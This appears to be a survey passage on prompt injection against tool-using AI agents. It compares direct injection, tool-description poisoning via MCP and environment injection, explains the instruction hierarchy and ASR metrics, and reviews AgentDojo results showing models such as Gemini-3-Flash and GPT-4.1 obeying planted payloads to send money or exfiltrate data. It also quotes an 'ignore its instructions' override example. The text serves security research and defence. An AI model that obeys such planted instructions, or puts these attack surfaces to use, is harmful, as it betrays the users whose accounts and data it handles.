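# Instructions planted in tool descriptions and in an AI agent's environment, compared with direct prompt injection

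## How an agent reads instructions, and where an attacker can plant them

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model acts on that text as if its user had asked. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as programs that search a mailbox or open a web page, and reading their results. An agent that follows a planted instruction may forward mail or delete files, which is more harmful than the bad answer a chatbot would give.

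An agent reads text from several sources. Users type requests, tool providers write descriptions of their tools, and the tools return pages and messages that almost anyone could have written. Researchers have planted instructions in each of these places and found that agents obey them anywhere from almost never to almost always. Some of that variation comes from what the experimenters chose to count, so this section starts with what a model receives during one ordinary task.

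### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user types "summarise my unread email" into an assistant that has access to a mailbox. The model reaches the mailbox only through a harness, the software that assembles the text the model reads, runs its tool calls and applies permissions.

The harness starts with the system prompt, in which the company that built the assistant sets out its role and rules. It then adds the tool descriptions, which each tool's provider supplies to tell the model what the tool does and how to call it. In this example, one tool might list messages, another might open them and a third might send them. The user's four-word message comes after these descriptions.

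The model replies with a tool call, a short structured text that names the mail-listing tool and gives its arguments. The harness runs the call and sends the model a longer input. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, this input contains the tool definitions, the original request, the model's own call and the tool's output. Here the output is the unread mail, with senders, subject lines and bodies. Until now, the developer, the tool's provider and the user had written everything in the model's input. Now it can also contain text from anyone who knows the user's email address. The model may write its summary at once or call another tool, for example to open an attachment, and each further call brings in more text from outside.

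If the company that built the assistant also wrote the mail tools, their descriptions are as trustworthy as the system prompt, but often someone else wrote them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is an open standard by which agents discover, describe and call tools offered by separate servers. According to *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks through tool descriptions, the harness connects to each server, receives the names and natural-language descriptions of its tools, and loads them into the model's context or system prompt before the user asks for anything. One agent can connect to many servers, and the descriptions all go into the same context, so text that came with a calendar tool can affect how the agent uses the mail tool, even if the agent never calls the calendar tool.

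Tool descriptions do not always load at the start of a task. OpenAI's newer models support tool search, which holds back rarely used definitions until the model looks for them, so a description written by a third party can enter the model's context partway through.

A skill is a package of instructions and files that an agent loads to learn how to do a kind of task, such as filling in a company's expense forms. Like a tool description, it may come from an author the user doesn't know. But it can be much longer, and an agent typically opens the full text only when a task calls for it. Users install a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions, not just treat them as information.

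### Why a model can take data for an instruction

A person reading the same mailbox could easily tell the boss's request from a line in a stranger's message, because the two arrive by different routes. A language model receives both by the same route. As the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens", which are the word fragments in which a model reads text.

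The application labels each message with a role, such as user or tool, and an email's author cannot simply change that label. But the model receives the labels as more tokens in the same sequence. Nothing in the architecture prevents text labeled as tool output from influencing the model's next step the way a user's text does. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a web form's contents end up running as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately. Today's language models have no such separation, and any priority they give one source over another is learned in training.

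Developers also cannot simply train a model to disregard every instruction it finds in data, because users often want it to follow some of them. A programmer who asks an agent to add a feature expects it to respect the conventions in the project's README file. That file reaches the model as tool output, just as a malicious email would.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper that proposes a defence, reports that agents can often identify a prompt injection when explicitly asked whether a text contains one, yet act on the same kind of instruction in the middle of a task. The paper calls this an awareness–action gap. If this is right, a model's ability to describe prompt injection is poor evidence of how it will behave when it has access to a mailbox.

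### The instruction hierarchy

Developers' main answer inside the model is an instruction hierarchy: a ranking of sources, which they train the model to apply when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, contains the most explicit published version. It has five levels of authority and a sixth category with none:

1. Root: rules in the Model Spec itself that no message can override.
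2. System: further rules that only OpenAI can set.
3. Developer: instructions from the company building on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using the product.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.
6. No authority: tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text wherever it appears.

If an unread email contains an instruction to forward other mail, the assistant should by default treat that instruction as information about the email. It might mention the instruction in the summary, but it should not forward anything.

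The rule has one difficult exception, which is that users and developers can delegate authority to a tool's output, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI gives the example of a coding assistant, which should normally follow README files and AGENTS files, where programmers leave directions for agents. In less obvious cases, OpenAI asks the model to use judgment. The model should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task, and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage, the model should ask the user. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and say that it is guessing. The source of an instruction also matters. An AGENTS file in the project's own folder deserves more trust than a text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

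OpenAI added the language on implicit delegation in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It revised the Model Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026, and its summaries of those revisions list no change to the authority of tool outputs.

So the written policy lets the model follow an instruction in a tool's output if it judges that the user would have wanted that, and an attacker can target this judgment. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible requests, more than crude attempts to override the model's orders.

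A policy is also only a target for training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its released models fall short of the Spec. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach something contrary to it, and no training process covers every situation. A model can also produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation. This last problem seems the most worrying for prompt injection, because a model could learn to reject payloads (the planted texts) that look like those in its training data without learning to check who wrote them.

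Benchmarks can test the ranking one boundary at a time. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) has one set of conflicts between the system prompt and the user and another between the user and a tool's output. In one illustration, similar to the mailbox example, the user asks for the latest emails and the tool's output contains a conflicting instruction. The benchmark also includes conflict-free settings, without which a model that refuses everything or fails at ordinary tasks would look robust.

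### Where tool descriptions sit

The ranking includes tool outputs but not tool descriptions, so we have to infer a description's likely authority from how developers' interfaces assemble the context.

*Define tools*, a page in Anthropic's current developer documentation, shows the template for the system prompt that Anthropic's API builds when a developer sends a request with tools. The tool definitions go near the top, followed by the developer's own system prompt. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes a similar arrangement, in which function definitions are "injected into the system message" in a syntax the model has been trained on. At both companies, text written by a tool's provider therefore goes into the part of the context that otherwise holds the most trusted instructions. A developer who connects an outside MCP server puts a third party's text there, perhaps without having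 read it.

Agents follow tool descriptions partly because of their position and partly because the descriptions are supposed to direct the model. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work, and advises developers to state in them when the model should and should not use the tool. These statements are effectively instructions, and a model that ignored them would use tools badly, so training pushes towards compliance. Wang and colleagues write that an agent using MCP takes the whole of a poisoned description as a true account of the tool and may treat the malicious part as one more step in using it.

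The Model Spec does not settle how much authority a poisoned tool description should have. OpenAI states that a system or developer message lists the available tools, and that an instruction takes the authority of the message containing it. A poisoned description would then have the developer's authority, or even OpenAI's. But the same document treats text in JSON, a common data format, as quoted material with no authority in any message. Developers write tool definitions in JSON, so under this rule the description would have no authority. Testing is needed to find out which reading a trained model follows more closely. The placement of descriptions is a reason to suspect that models give them extra authority, but it does not prove that they do.

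### Three surfaces and two kinds of direct injection

A surface is the part of the agent's input where an attacker places a payload. In direct prompt injection, the surface is the user's own turn. Indirect prompt injection uses any other surface and takes two main forms. In tool poisoning, the payload is in a tool's description or other metadata. In environment injection, it is in data the agent reads while working, such as the body of an unread email.

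| Part of the context | Who writes it | When the model reads it | Default authority in the Model Spec | Attack through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's developer | Before the user's turn | Developer | None of the three |
| Tool description | The tool's provider | Usually before the user's turn | No level of its own | Tool poisoning |
| User's turn | The user, plus anything pasted in | At the start of the task | User, with none for quoted text | Direct injection |
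| Tool output | Whoever wrote the data | After a tool call | None, unless someone delegates it | Environment injection |

Other writers define prompt injection differently. OpenAI's essay on resisting attacks defines it as instructions in external content, which covers only the indirect kind. Willison, who coined the term for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, complains that many people now think it means a user tricking a chatbot into saying something embarrassing.

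Ying and colleagues write the difference down formally. In their notation an agent $\mathcal{A}$ chooses a tool call $T_t$ at step $t$ from the system instruction $I_{\text{sys}}$, the user's query $I_u$, the history of earlier steps $H_{t-1}$ and the content it has retrieved, $C_t$:

$$T_t = \mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}}, I_u, H_{t-1}, C_t)$$

A direct attack replaces $I_u$ with $I_u \oplus \delta_{\text{dir}}$, the user's query with a payload added. An indirect attack leaves the query unchanged and replaces $C_t$ with $C_t \oplus \delta_{\text{ind}}$. The attacker cannot alter $I_{\text{sys}}$ or the tools. This assumption is reasonable for emails and web pages, but it excludes tool poisoning. The formula has no term for tool descriptions, which in practice sit beside $I_{\text{sys}}$, the only input assumed to be safe.

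Their direct attacker is the user, but "direct injection" also refers to a second situation, and the Model Spec has an example of each. In the first, a customer tells a car dealer's assistant to ignore its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. The user is the attacker and the dealer is the victim. In the second, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for help writing an email about it. The article ends with a line, which the user probably hasn't read, asking the assistant to search the user's mail for sensitive information and send it to an outside address. Here the user is the victim, and a third party's instruction arrives in the user's own message. OpenAI wants the model to work out where pasted text begins and ends, treat it as if it were in quotation marks, and check with the user before doing anything consequential. In the example, the assistant drafts the email, asks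 about the odd line, and sends nothing.

The meaning of an experiment that compares injection surfaces depends on whether the user is the attacker in the direct case. If so, moving from direct to environment injection changes the attacker, the victim and the rule under test. The direct figure measures how well the developer's rules hold against users, while the environment figure measures how well the user's wishes hold against third parties, so a gap between them does not isolate the effect of position. If the user is innocent and someone else wrote the injected text, the comparison is much cleaner, because the attacker wants the same thing from the same victim and only the location of the text changes.

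Success rates for direct injection can also mislead, because many test goals are things a user may legitimately request. If the owner of a mailbox asks an agent to forward a message to a given address, the agent should normally do it. When an experiment places that same request in the user's turn and counts it as an attack, a high success rate partly measures ordinary instruction-following. The model may be unable to tell the two cases apart, since an honest request and a pasted payload can consist of the same tokens. The difference lies in the scenario the experimenter has in mind, so readers need to know that scenario before they interpret the success rate.

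Ying and colleagues tested models without defenses, using the plainest attack, which just appends the attacker's task. They measured a success rate of 97% for direct injection and 2.78% for indirect. The direct figure comes from a benchmark built on seven text-processing tasks, and the indirect one from AgentDojo, where agents use tools in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings. The tests therefore differ in their tasks and the attackers' goals as well as in the attack surface, so the gap doesn't show that models have learned to distrust retrieved content. The style of the payload also matters a great deal, since the success rate within the indirect tests alone ran from about 2% to 45% across seven styles of attack.

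### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts in which the attacker's goal is carried out:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal}}{\text{all attack runs}}$$

An agent cannot obey a payload it never reads, however, and in a large mailbox or on a long web page it may well never read it. Conditional ASR therefore counts only the runs in which the agent did:

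$$\text{conditional ASR} = \frac{\text{runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal}}{\text{runs in which the agent reads the payload}}$$

Suppose a researcher plants a payload in one email and runs the agent 200 times. The agent opens that email in 80 runs, and in 40 of those it does what the attacker wanted. The ASR is 40/200, or 20%, while the conditional ASR, which counts only the runs where the agent opened the email, is 40/80, or 50%. The ASR equals the exposure rate (80/200, or 40%) multiplied by the conditional ASR.

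The 20% figure is more useful for deciding whether to deploy this agent on this mailbox, because a payload that goes unread does no harm. The 50% figure shows how readily the model follows planted instructions once it has read them. The choice between them matters most when comparing attack surfaces. If a tool description loads at the start, the model sees it in every run, so its two rates are the same. A poisoned description that succeeded in 30% of runs would look more dangerous than the email on plain ASR (20%) and less dangerous on conditional ASR (50%).

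Conditional ASR has a weakness, because the agent's behaviour determines which runs count. An agent that opens only messages relevant to the request will meet payloads in different situations from one that opens everything, so their conditional rates describe different sets of runs. Plain ASR can make an incompetent agent look secure, because an agent that often fails to find the mailbox will seldom obey the instructions in it. Careful studies therefore also report utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes.

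Researchers also calculate the success rate in other ways, so two teams could report different rates from the same transcripts. Wang and colleagues divide by only the runs that produced valid output. In the example above, if 40 of the 200 runs had ended in malformed output, their rule would raise the rate from 20% to 25%. They count a run as a success only when the agent calls a different, legitimate tool to carry out the instruction in the poisoned description. If the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, they record a failure, even though the description clearly influenced the agent. They also score the call the model decides to make, before any tool has run.

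### How the research began

Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022. The same year, Perez and Ribeiro studied attacks in which text in the user's input overrides the developer's instructions to the model. Ying and colleagues still include a technique from that paper among the seven they test. In 2022, the typical target was a model that could only write text.

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues placed the attacker's instructions outside the user's message. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of the field by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), credits them with demonstrating indirect prompt injection against several applications then in real use. Their work showed that the attack could succeed, but not how often. InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, measured success rates. It tested 30 agents with tools on 1,054 cases, with the instructions hidden in what a tool returned,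 such as a user review. GPT-4, working in a format that alternates written reasoning with tool calls, followed the injected instructions in roughly a quarter of cases, and more often when reinforcing text accompanied them. The benchmark's design has lasted, but that figure is now of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old.

InjecAgent simulated a single exchange. AgentDojo later let agents take several steps in an environment that changes as they act. Both placed their payloads in tool outputs. Tool descriptions drew little attention until 2025, when Beurer-Kellner and Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs described attacks that use tool descriptions in MCP and named them tool poisoning.

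## The same text in a tool's output and in its description: 13 models compared

Researchers first studied attacks through tool outputs and tool descriptions in separate experiments, whose success rates are hard to compare. Arman, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested the same payload in each place, with the same tasks, on 13 models from six developers. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of attempts on average when the payload was in a tool's output, and in 74.6% when it was in the tool's description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% for the output and 6.8% for the description.

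### AgentDojo

The experiment uses the benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. It simulates four settings, called suites. In the workspace suite, the agent handles email, a calendar and cloud files. In the Slack suite, it reads and posts messages and opens web pages. The travel suite covers flights, restaurants and car rentals, and the banking suite covers payments and statements. The data are invented, but the agent's tool calls change them. For example, a message the agent sends is added to the simulated account.

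Each suite has a list of ordinary user tasks and a list of attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal. Banking has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which make 144 pairs. In one pair, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The first release had 629 pairs. Version 1.2.1 has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection. All the added pairs are in the workspace suite.

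After each run, a short program inspects the simulated accounts and the agent's answer. It records separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred such checks to using a second language model as a judge, because a payload that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The checks can give wrong results if their code has bugs. Technical staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) fixed various bugs in the default scenarios, according to its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Arman and colleagues corrected three of the banking checks, which had missed attacks that reached the intended result by an unexpected route. The checks also count a partly completed attack as a failure. One travel goal in the 2024 tests had two unrelated parts, and GPT-4o often completed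 one of them, but the goal's success rate against the model was 0%.

### One payload, two positions

Arman and colleagues ran each pair of user task and attacker's goal twice, once with the payload appended to an attacker-controlled tool's output and once with the same payload, byte for byte, appended to that tool's description. They kept the success check and the rest of the agent's setup the same. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next token each time and so removes most of the randomness between runs. They made 6,830 attempts, half with the payload in each location.

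The payload is a fixed template that presents the attacker's goal as a required step in using the tool. Only the goal changes from one pair to the next.

In both runs the attacker is whoever supplies the tool. AgentDojo's own attacks instead put payloads where outsiders could plausibly write, such as the body of a message. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that those payloads sit within realistic content rather than after the tool's response. This difference may matter because Debenedetti and colleagues found that payloads towards the end of a tool's response succeeded most often against GPT-4o, in up to 70% of cases on average. The figures for tool output below may therefore be higher than an outsider could achieve by sending an email.

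Moving the text from a tool's description to its output also changes more than its position. The researchers report plain ASR, not conditional ASR, so an output attack counts as a failure if the agent never calls the tool. A sentence about what must happen before a tool is used also makes less sense once the tool has already run. Using identical text is the fairest simple control, but the message may not be equally plausible in both places.

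### Results by model

Arman and colleagues call each combination of a model and a suite a cell, which gives 52 cells. The table shows each model's average across its four cells, in order of output ASR. The last column, explained below, shows how much a tester would miss by testing outputs alone.

| Model | Pairs tested on each surface | Output ASR (%) | Description ASR (%) | Missed by testing outputs alone (points) |
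|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 403 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 403 | 8.8 | 74.6 | 65.8 |
| Ministral-3B | 175 | 16.6 | 19.7 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 175 | 32.0 | 33.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 403 | 32.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 175 | 40.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 175 | 42.3 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 403 | 45.4 | 44.6 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 403 | 48.5 | 31.1 | 3.1 |
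| DeepSeek-V3 | 175 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 53.3 | 27.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 175 | 54.9 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 175 | 61.6 | 53.6 | 0.0 |

Across the 52 cells, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 37.5% for tool outputs and 31.5% for tool descriptions. The mean of the higher ASR in each cell was 46.5%.

The six-point difference between outputs and descriptions means little, because it depends on counting every cell equally. If every attempt counts equally instead, the order reverses, with rates of about 30% for outputs and 32% for descriptions. This is because five of the models faced 403 pairs on each surface while the other eight faced only 175, and the five include Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the two models that are far more vulnerable to injections in descriptions.

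GPT-5.4 never obeyed a payload in a tool's output in 403 attempts, but it carried out the same kinds of goals in 29.4% of attempts when the payload was in a tool's description. Testing only outputs would have made it look immune. The description results also show that its resistance to payloads in outputs wasn't due to an inability to do what the attacker asked. The low rates of Ministral-3B, a far smaller model, are harder to interpret because it may sometimes have tried to obey and failed.

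GPT-5.4's results fit the Model Spec quite well, since OpenAI clearly denies authority to tool outputs in it but not to tool descriptions. But GPT-4.1 was much stronger on descriptions than on outputs, and it should have been weaker if models simply trusted whatever sits near the system prompt. Developers may have trained newer models against payloads in tool outputs, where most benchmarks put them, and done less about descriptions. That could explain why the output rate fell between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, but not why the description rate rose. The experiment records only what the models did, so it cannot establish the cause.

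In about half of the successful tool-description attacks on Gemini-3-Flash, the agent also finished the user's task. A user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed these attacks.

These opposite patterns may also explain why, according to Arman and colleagues, earlier work reported that injection through descriptions hardly worked compared with injection through outputs. They blame narrow choices of models. Based on their data, a team that tested only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B would have measured success rates of about 42% for outputs and 6% for descriptions. With only Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, it would have measured about 4% for outputs and 52% for descriptions.

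### How much depends on the pairing

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. To measure the interaction between model and surface, Arman and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in outcomes across the 6,830 attempts each factor accounts for. The surface alone accounts for 0.0%, the model alone for 6.5%, and the combination of the two for 16.7%.

The researchers attribute the whole 16.7% to the interaction between model and surface, which overstates the interaction's contribution. That figure covers all the differences among the 26 combinations of model and surface, including differences between models that exist regardless of surface. Subtracting the model's 6.5% leaves about 10% for the interaction, still much more than the surface contributes by itself, which is roughly zero.

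They also fitted two regressions to the individual successes and failures. In the first, moving the payload shifts every model's odds of obeying by the same factor. The second, which allows a different factor for each model, has 12 more parameters and fits far better (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1,036.4). The p-value, about $10^{-214}$, shouldn't be taken literally, because the test treats the attempts as independent when many share a user task or an attacker's goal. But the gaps for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 are large enough to show, without the p-value, that the effect of moving the payload differs between models.

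The attacker's goal also matters. Grouping attempts by model and goal accounts for 34.4% of the variation, twice as much as grouping them by model and surface, though partly because it creates many more groups.

### Results by suite

| Suite | Mean of 13 models: output / description (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini-3-Flash (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 38.7 / 36.4 | 57.8 / 8.9 | 5.6 / 77.8 | 0.0 / 18.1 |
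| Slack | 58.2 / 35.7 | 96.0 / 4.0 | 20.0 / 98.1 | 0.0 / 28.6 |
| Travel | 42.8 / 39.5 | 48.6 / 14.3 | 7.1 / 69.0 | 0.0 / 40.5 |
| Workspace | 10.2 / 14.4 | 17.1 / 0.0 | 2.7 / 53.6 | 0.0 / 30.4 |

The two largest gaps in the study were both in the Slack suite, in opposite directions. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 92 percentage points more often through tool outputs, while attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 78 points more often through tool descriptions. Output attacks also worked best overall in Slack. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues also measured a 92% success rate against GPT-4o in Slack, with a different payload. They suggested that Slack is easy to attack because outsiders control a large share of what its tools return. That explanation applies only partly here, because Arman and colleagues attached the payload directly to a tool's output.

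Workspace had the lowest rates on both surfaces. It was also the only suite where the average rate was higher for descriptions than for outputs, and only because of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. The other 11 models average about 12% on outputs and 9% on descriptions.

Most of the models with large gaps were weaker on the same placement in all four suites. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 were weaker on descriptions, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-oss-20B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Large were weaker on outputs. Qwen3-32B was weaker on descriptions in banking and workspace and on outputs in Slack and travel. Its gaps of 10 to 14 points nearly cancel out, so its averages in the first table are nearly equal.

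Outputs were worse by more than 10 points in 22 of the 52 cells, descriptions were worse by more than 10 points in 11, and the two were within 10 points of each other in 19.

### Ranking inversion

Someone choosing between two models may want to know which one resists injection better. If the answer depends on where the tester puts the payload, the pair shows a ranking inversion. Write $O$ for a model's mean output ASR and $D$ for its mean description ASR. Models $a$ and $b$ are inverted when

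$$(O_a - O_b)(D_a - D_b) < 0$$

For Gemini-3-Flash ($a$) and GPT-4.1 ($b$), the difference on outputs is 8.8 − 54.9 = −46.1 points, so Gemini-3-Flash looks much safer. On descriptions the difference is 74.6 − 6.8 = +67.8 points, so Gemini-3-Flash looks much more dangerous. The product of the two differences is negative, so the pair is inverted. Mistral-Large and Llama-3.3-70B are not inverted, because Mistral-Large has the higher rate on both surfaces.

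The output and description rankings put 35 of the 78 pairs of models in opposite orders (44.9%, with a 95% interval from 39.7% to 52.6%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on half of all pairs on average, so a model's place in the output ranking barely predicts its place in the description ranking.

The two extreme models account for fewer than half of the 35 inversions, with Gemini-3-Flash in 11 and GPT-5.4 in another 5. Among the other 11 models, 19 of 55 pairs (35%) are inverted. A few inversions mean little in practice because the models are almost tied on one surface. Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small, for instance, have output rates of 32.3% and 32.0%. The interval allows for this noise, since the researchers resampled the attempts and ranked the models afresh each time. It does not allow for the choice of models, and another 13 might give quite a different share of inverted pairs.

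A leaderboard based on injections in tool outputs may rank models correctly for agents whose tools all come from a trusted developer, but it is a poor guide for choosing a model to connect to outside MCP servers.

### What a test of outputs alone misses

The underestimation error measures how far the usual test falls short of the worse of the two surfaces. For model $m$ in suite $s$, let $O_{m,s}$ be the output ASR and $D_{m,s}$ the description ASR. The error in that cell is

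$$U_{m,s} = \max(O_{m,s}, D_{m,s}) - O_{m,s}$$

The error for a suite is zero if the injected text is at least as bad in a tool's output as in its description, and otherwise it is the gap between the two. A model's error is the average over its four suites.

GPT-4o was more vulnerable to instructions in tool outputs than in tool descriptions in the banking, Slack and workspace suites, so its error in those three is zero. In the travel suite, the attack success rate was 51.4% for descriptions and 45.7% for outputs, an error of 5.7 points. The average error over the four suites is 1.4 points.

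The median error is 1.4 points (GPT-4o), and five models have no error. The mean is higher, at 9.1 points (95% interval 4.4 to 14.3), because Gemini-3-Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4) account for about four fifths of the total. Without Gemini-3-Flash the mean falls to 4.4, and without either model it falls to 2.1.

For a typical model in this panel, testing only tool outputs gives nearly the right worst case. For two of the 13, neither of them obscure, the result is badly wrong. Arman and colleagues rightly separate these two findings, because the 9.1-point average suggests a moderate, widespread problem that the data don't show.

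The smaller errors may be partly noise. The error is based on the larger of two measured rates, and chance alone can make one rate larger, so the error tends to be above zero even when the true rates are equal. Ministral-3B's 4-point error in Slack comes from three successes instead of two, out of 25 attempts.

### Predicting the riskier surface in a new setting

If a model's weaker surface were a stable trait, a tester could identify it in one setting and rely on that finding in another. Arman and colleagues tested this by holding out one suite at a time. For each model, they averaged the two rates over the other three suites, predicted that the surface with the higher average would also be the worse one in the held-out suite, and checked the prediction. With 13 models and four suites, this made 52 predictions.

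The prediction was right in 40 of the 52 cases (76.9%). Attacks on the predicted surface would have succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for always using outputs and 46.5% for knowing the worse surface in advance. However, the intervals around these results are wide, and the interval for the gain over always using outputs includes zero.

In the published cell rates, tool outputs are the worse surface, or tie with descriptions, in 34 of the 52 cells, so a rule that always guessed "outputs" would be right 65% of the time. The prediction gets only six more cells right. The whole gain of 6.5 points comes from Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, for which the worse surface never changes. For the other 11 models, the prediction did about 0.9 points worse than always choosing outputs. It was wrong about Qwen3-32B in all four suites and about Mistral-Small in three.

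Only strong preferences therefore seem to carry over between suites, at least within AgentDojo. A tester who finds a 50-point gap in one suite can expect a gap in the same direction in the next.

Knowing who developed a model does not replace testing it. When the researchers predicted a model's weaker surface using only models from other developers, the attack rate fell to 30.5%, seven percentage points below the rate from always choosing tool outputs. Models from the same developer can also differ completely, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 do.

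### How far the results reach

Arman and colleagues repeated the comparison outside AgentDojo with a small agent that called tools through a native function-calling interface. They tested four models in four scenarios: stealing a document, stealing contacts, redirecting a payment and deleting a file. They ran each model 20 times per surface.

| Model | AgentDojo: output / description (%) | Small replication: output / description (%) |
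|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8 / 74.6 | 0 / 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9 / 6.8 | 100 / 50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4 / 44.6 | 65 / 65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3 / 4.7 | 25 / 75 |

The researchers take this as a qualitative confirmation, and it is one for three of the models, but Llama-3.3-70B reversed direction. In AgentDojo it was among the models most resistant to payloads in descriptions, while here it followed three quarters of them. The reversal could be an accident of the scenarios, because four simple scenarios, each repeated five times at temperature zero, amount to only about four independent tests per model and surface. Still, it is evidence against treating the weaker surface as a fixed property of a model, regardless of the tasks and the harness. It is safer to conclude only that different models can be weak in different places, and that a tester has to measure both surfaces in a setting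 close to the one where the agent will work.

All the main results also use one payload template. On a subset of models prone to description attacks, the researchers removed parts of the template one at a time. The description ASR stayed between 46.7% and 58.3%, compared with 42.2% for the full version, and a bare instruction still reached 21.7%, so the weakness evidently doesn't depend on one phrase. But these are all variants of a single text, and the researchers report them for descriptions only. A different kind of payload might work better in outputs and change how the two surfaces compare for some models. The researchers acknowledge that settling this would require testing several independent kinds of payload on both surfaces.

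A fixed payload is also a weak form of attack. In work published in January 2025, CAISI's staff and the UK AI Security Institute tested an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and new attacks developed against that model succeeded in 81%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that fixed attacks often make defences look better than they are. GPT-5.4 resisted this payload all 403 times it appeared in a tool's output, but a determined attacker might do better.

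The samples are also small, especially for the eight models with 175 pairs per surface. Their Slack results cover only 25 of the 105 available pairs. GPT-4.1's 96% is 24 successes in 25, which is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 99%. The numbers of pairs suggest that these models faced only five user tasks in each suite, crossed with every attacker's goal, so one unusual task could change a rate noticeably. These limits are too small to explain a gap of 92 points, but they make gaps of 5 or 10 points in the smaller cells unreliable. The other five models' larger samples cover all the banking and Slack pairs, but only 42 of 140 travel pairs and 112 of 560 workspace pairs.

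The 13 models include none from Anthropic, and those from OpenAI and Google are no longer the newest. Later models can be much harder to attack through the environment. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that under one fixed payload, agents running GPT-5.6 and Claude models were almost immune to environment injection, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was measurably more susceptible. GPT-5.4's results are a reason not to assume that the GPT-5.6 and Claude models would be as safe from poisoned tool descriptions.

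Arman and colleagues also never put the payload in the user's turn. Their results show that GPT-5.4 gives more weight to a tool's description than to its output, but they don't show whether it would follow the same text more readily if it came from the user. The study doesn't distinguish among the many places in an environment where an outsider could write, because every output payload came from a tool that the attacker controlled.

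## User prompts, tools, skills and environments compared across 14 task domains

Arman and colleagues' comparison leaves out the user's turn, but the earlier *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) includes it. They gave agents built on 13 models ordinary jobs in ten settings, such as IT management and investment. They put an attacker's instruction either after the user's request (direct injection) or in a tool's response (indirect injection). The instruction was to call a harmful tool that the attacker had installed alongside the legitimate ones, and the attack succeeded if the agent called it. Direct attacks succeeded 72.68% of the time on average and indirect ones 27.55%.

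The user in these tests has no malicious intent. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts the prompt on its way to the agent, or who sells prompt-writing services. The main difference between the direct and indirect tests is therefore where the attacker puts the malicious instructions.

Nine of the 13 agents completed less than a third of their ordinary tasks when not under attack, and the one that used Mixtral-8x7B completed none. An agent always reads the user's turn, but it reads a tool's response only if it calls the tool successfully, so a weak agent may never see an indirect attack. For the four models that completed at least half of their tasks, the average rates were 83.2% for direct attacks and 52.6% for indirect ones, which narrows the gap from 45 points to 31. GPT-4o had almost no gap, with 60.35% for direct attacks and 62.45% for indirect ones. It refused 20% of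 the direct attack tasks but only 6.5% of the indirect ones.

These models are several generations old, so their success rates are now history. The difficulty of telling resistance from incompetence also affects newer results.

### The DecodingTrust-Agent experiment

In May 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *DecodingTrust Agent Platform (DTap)*. They built simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal, Slack and Salesforce. Agents use them through MCP servers that copy the real tools' names and descriptions. The tasks cover 14 domains, from office workflow and coding to law and medicine.

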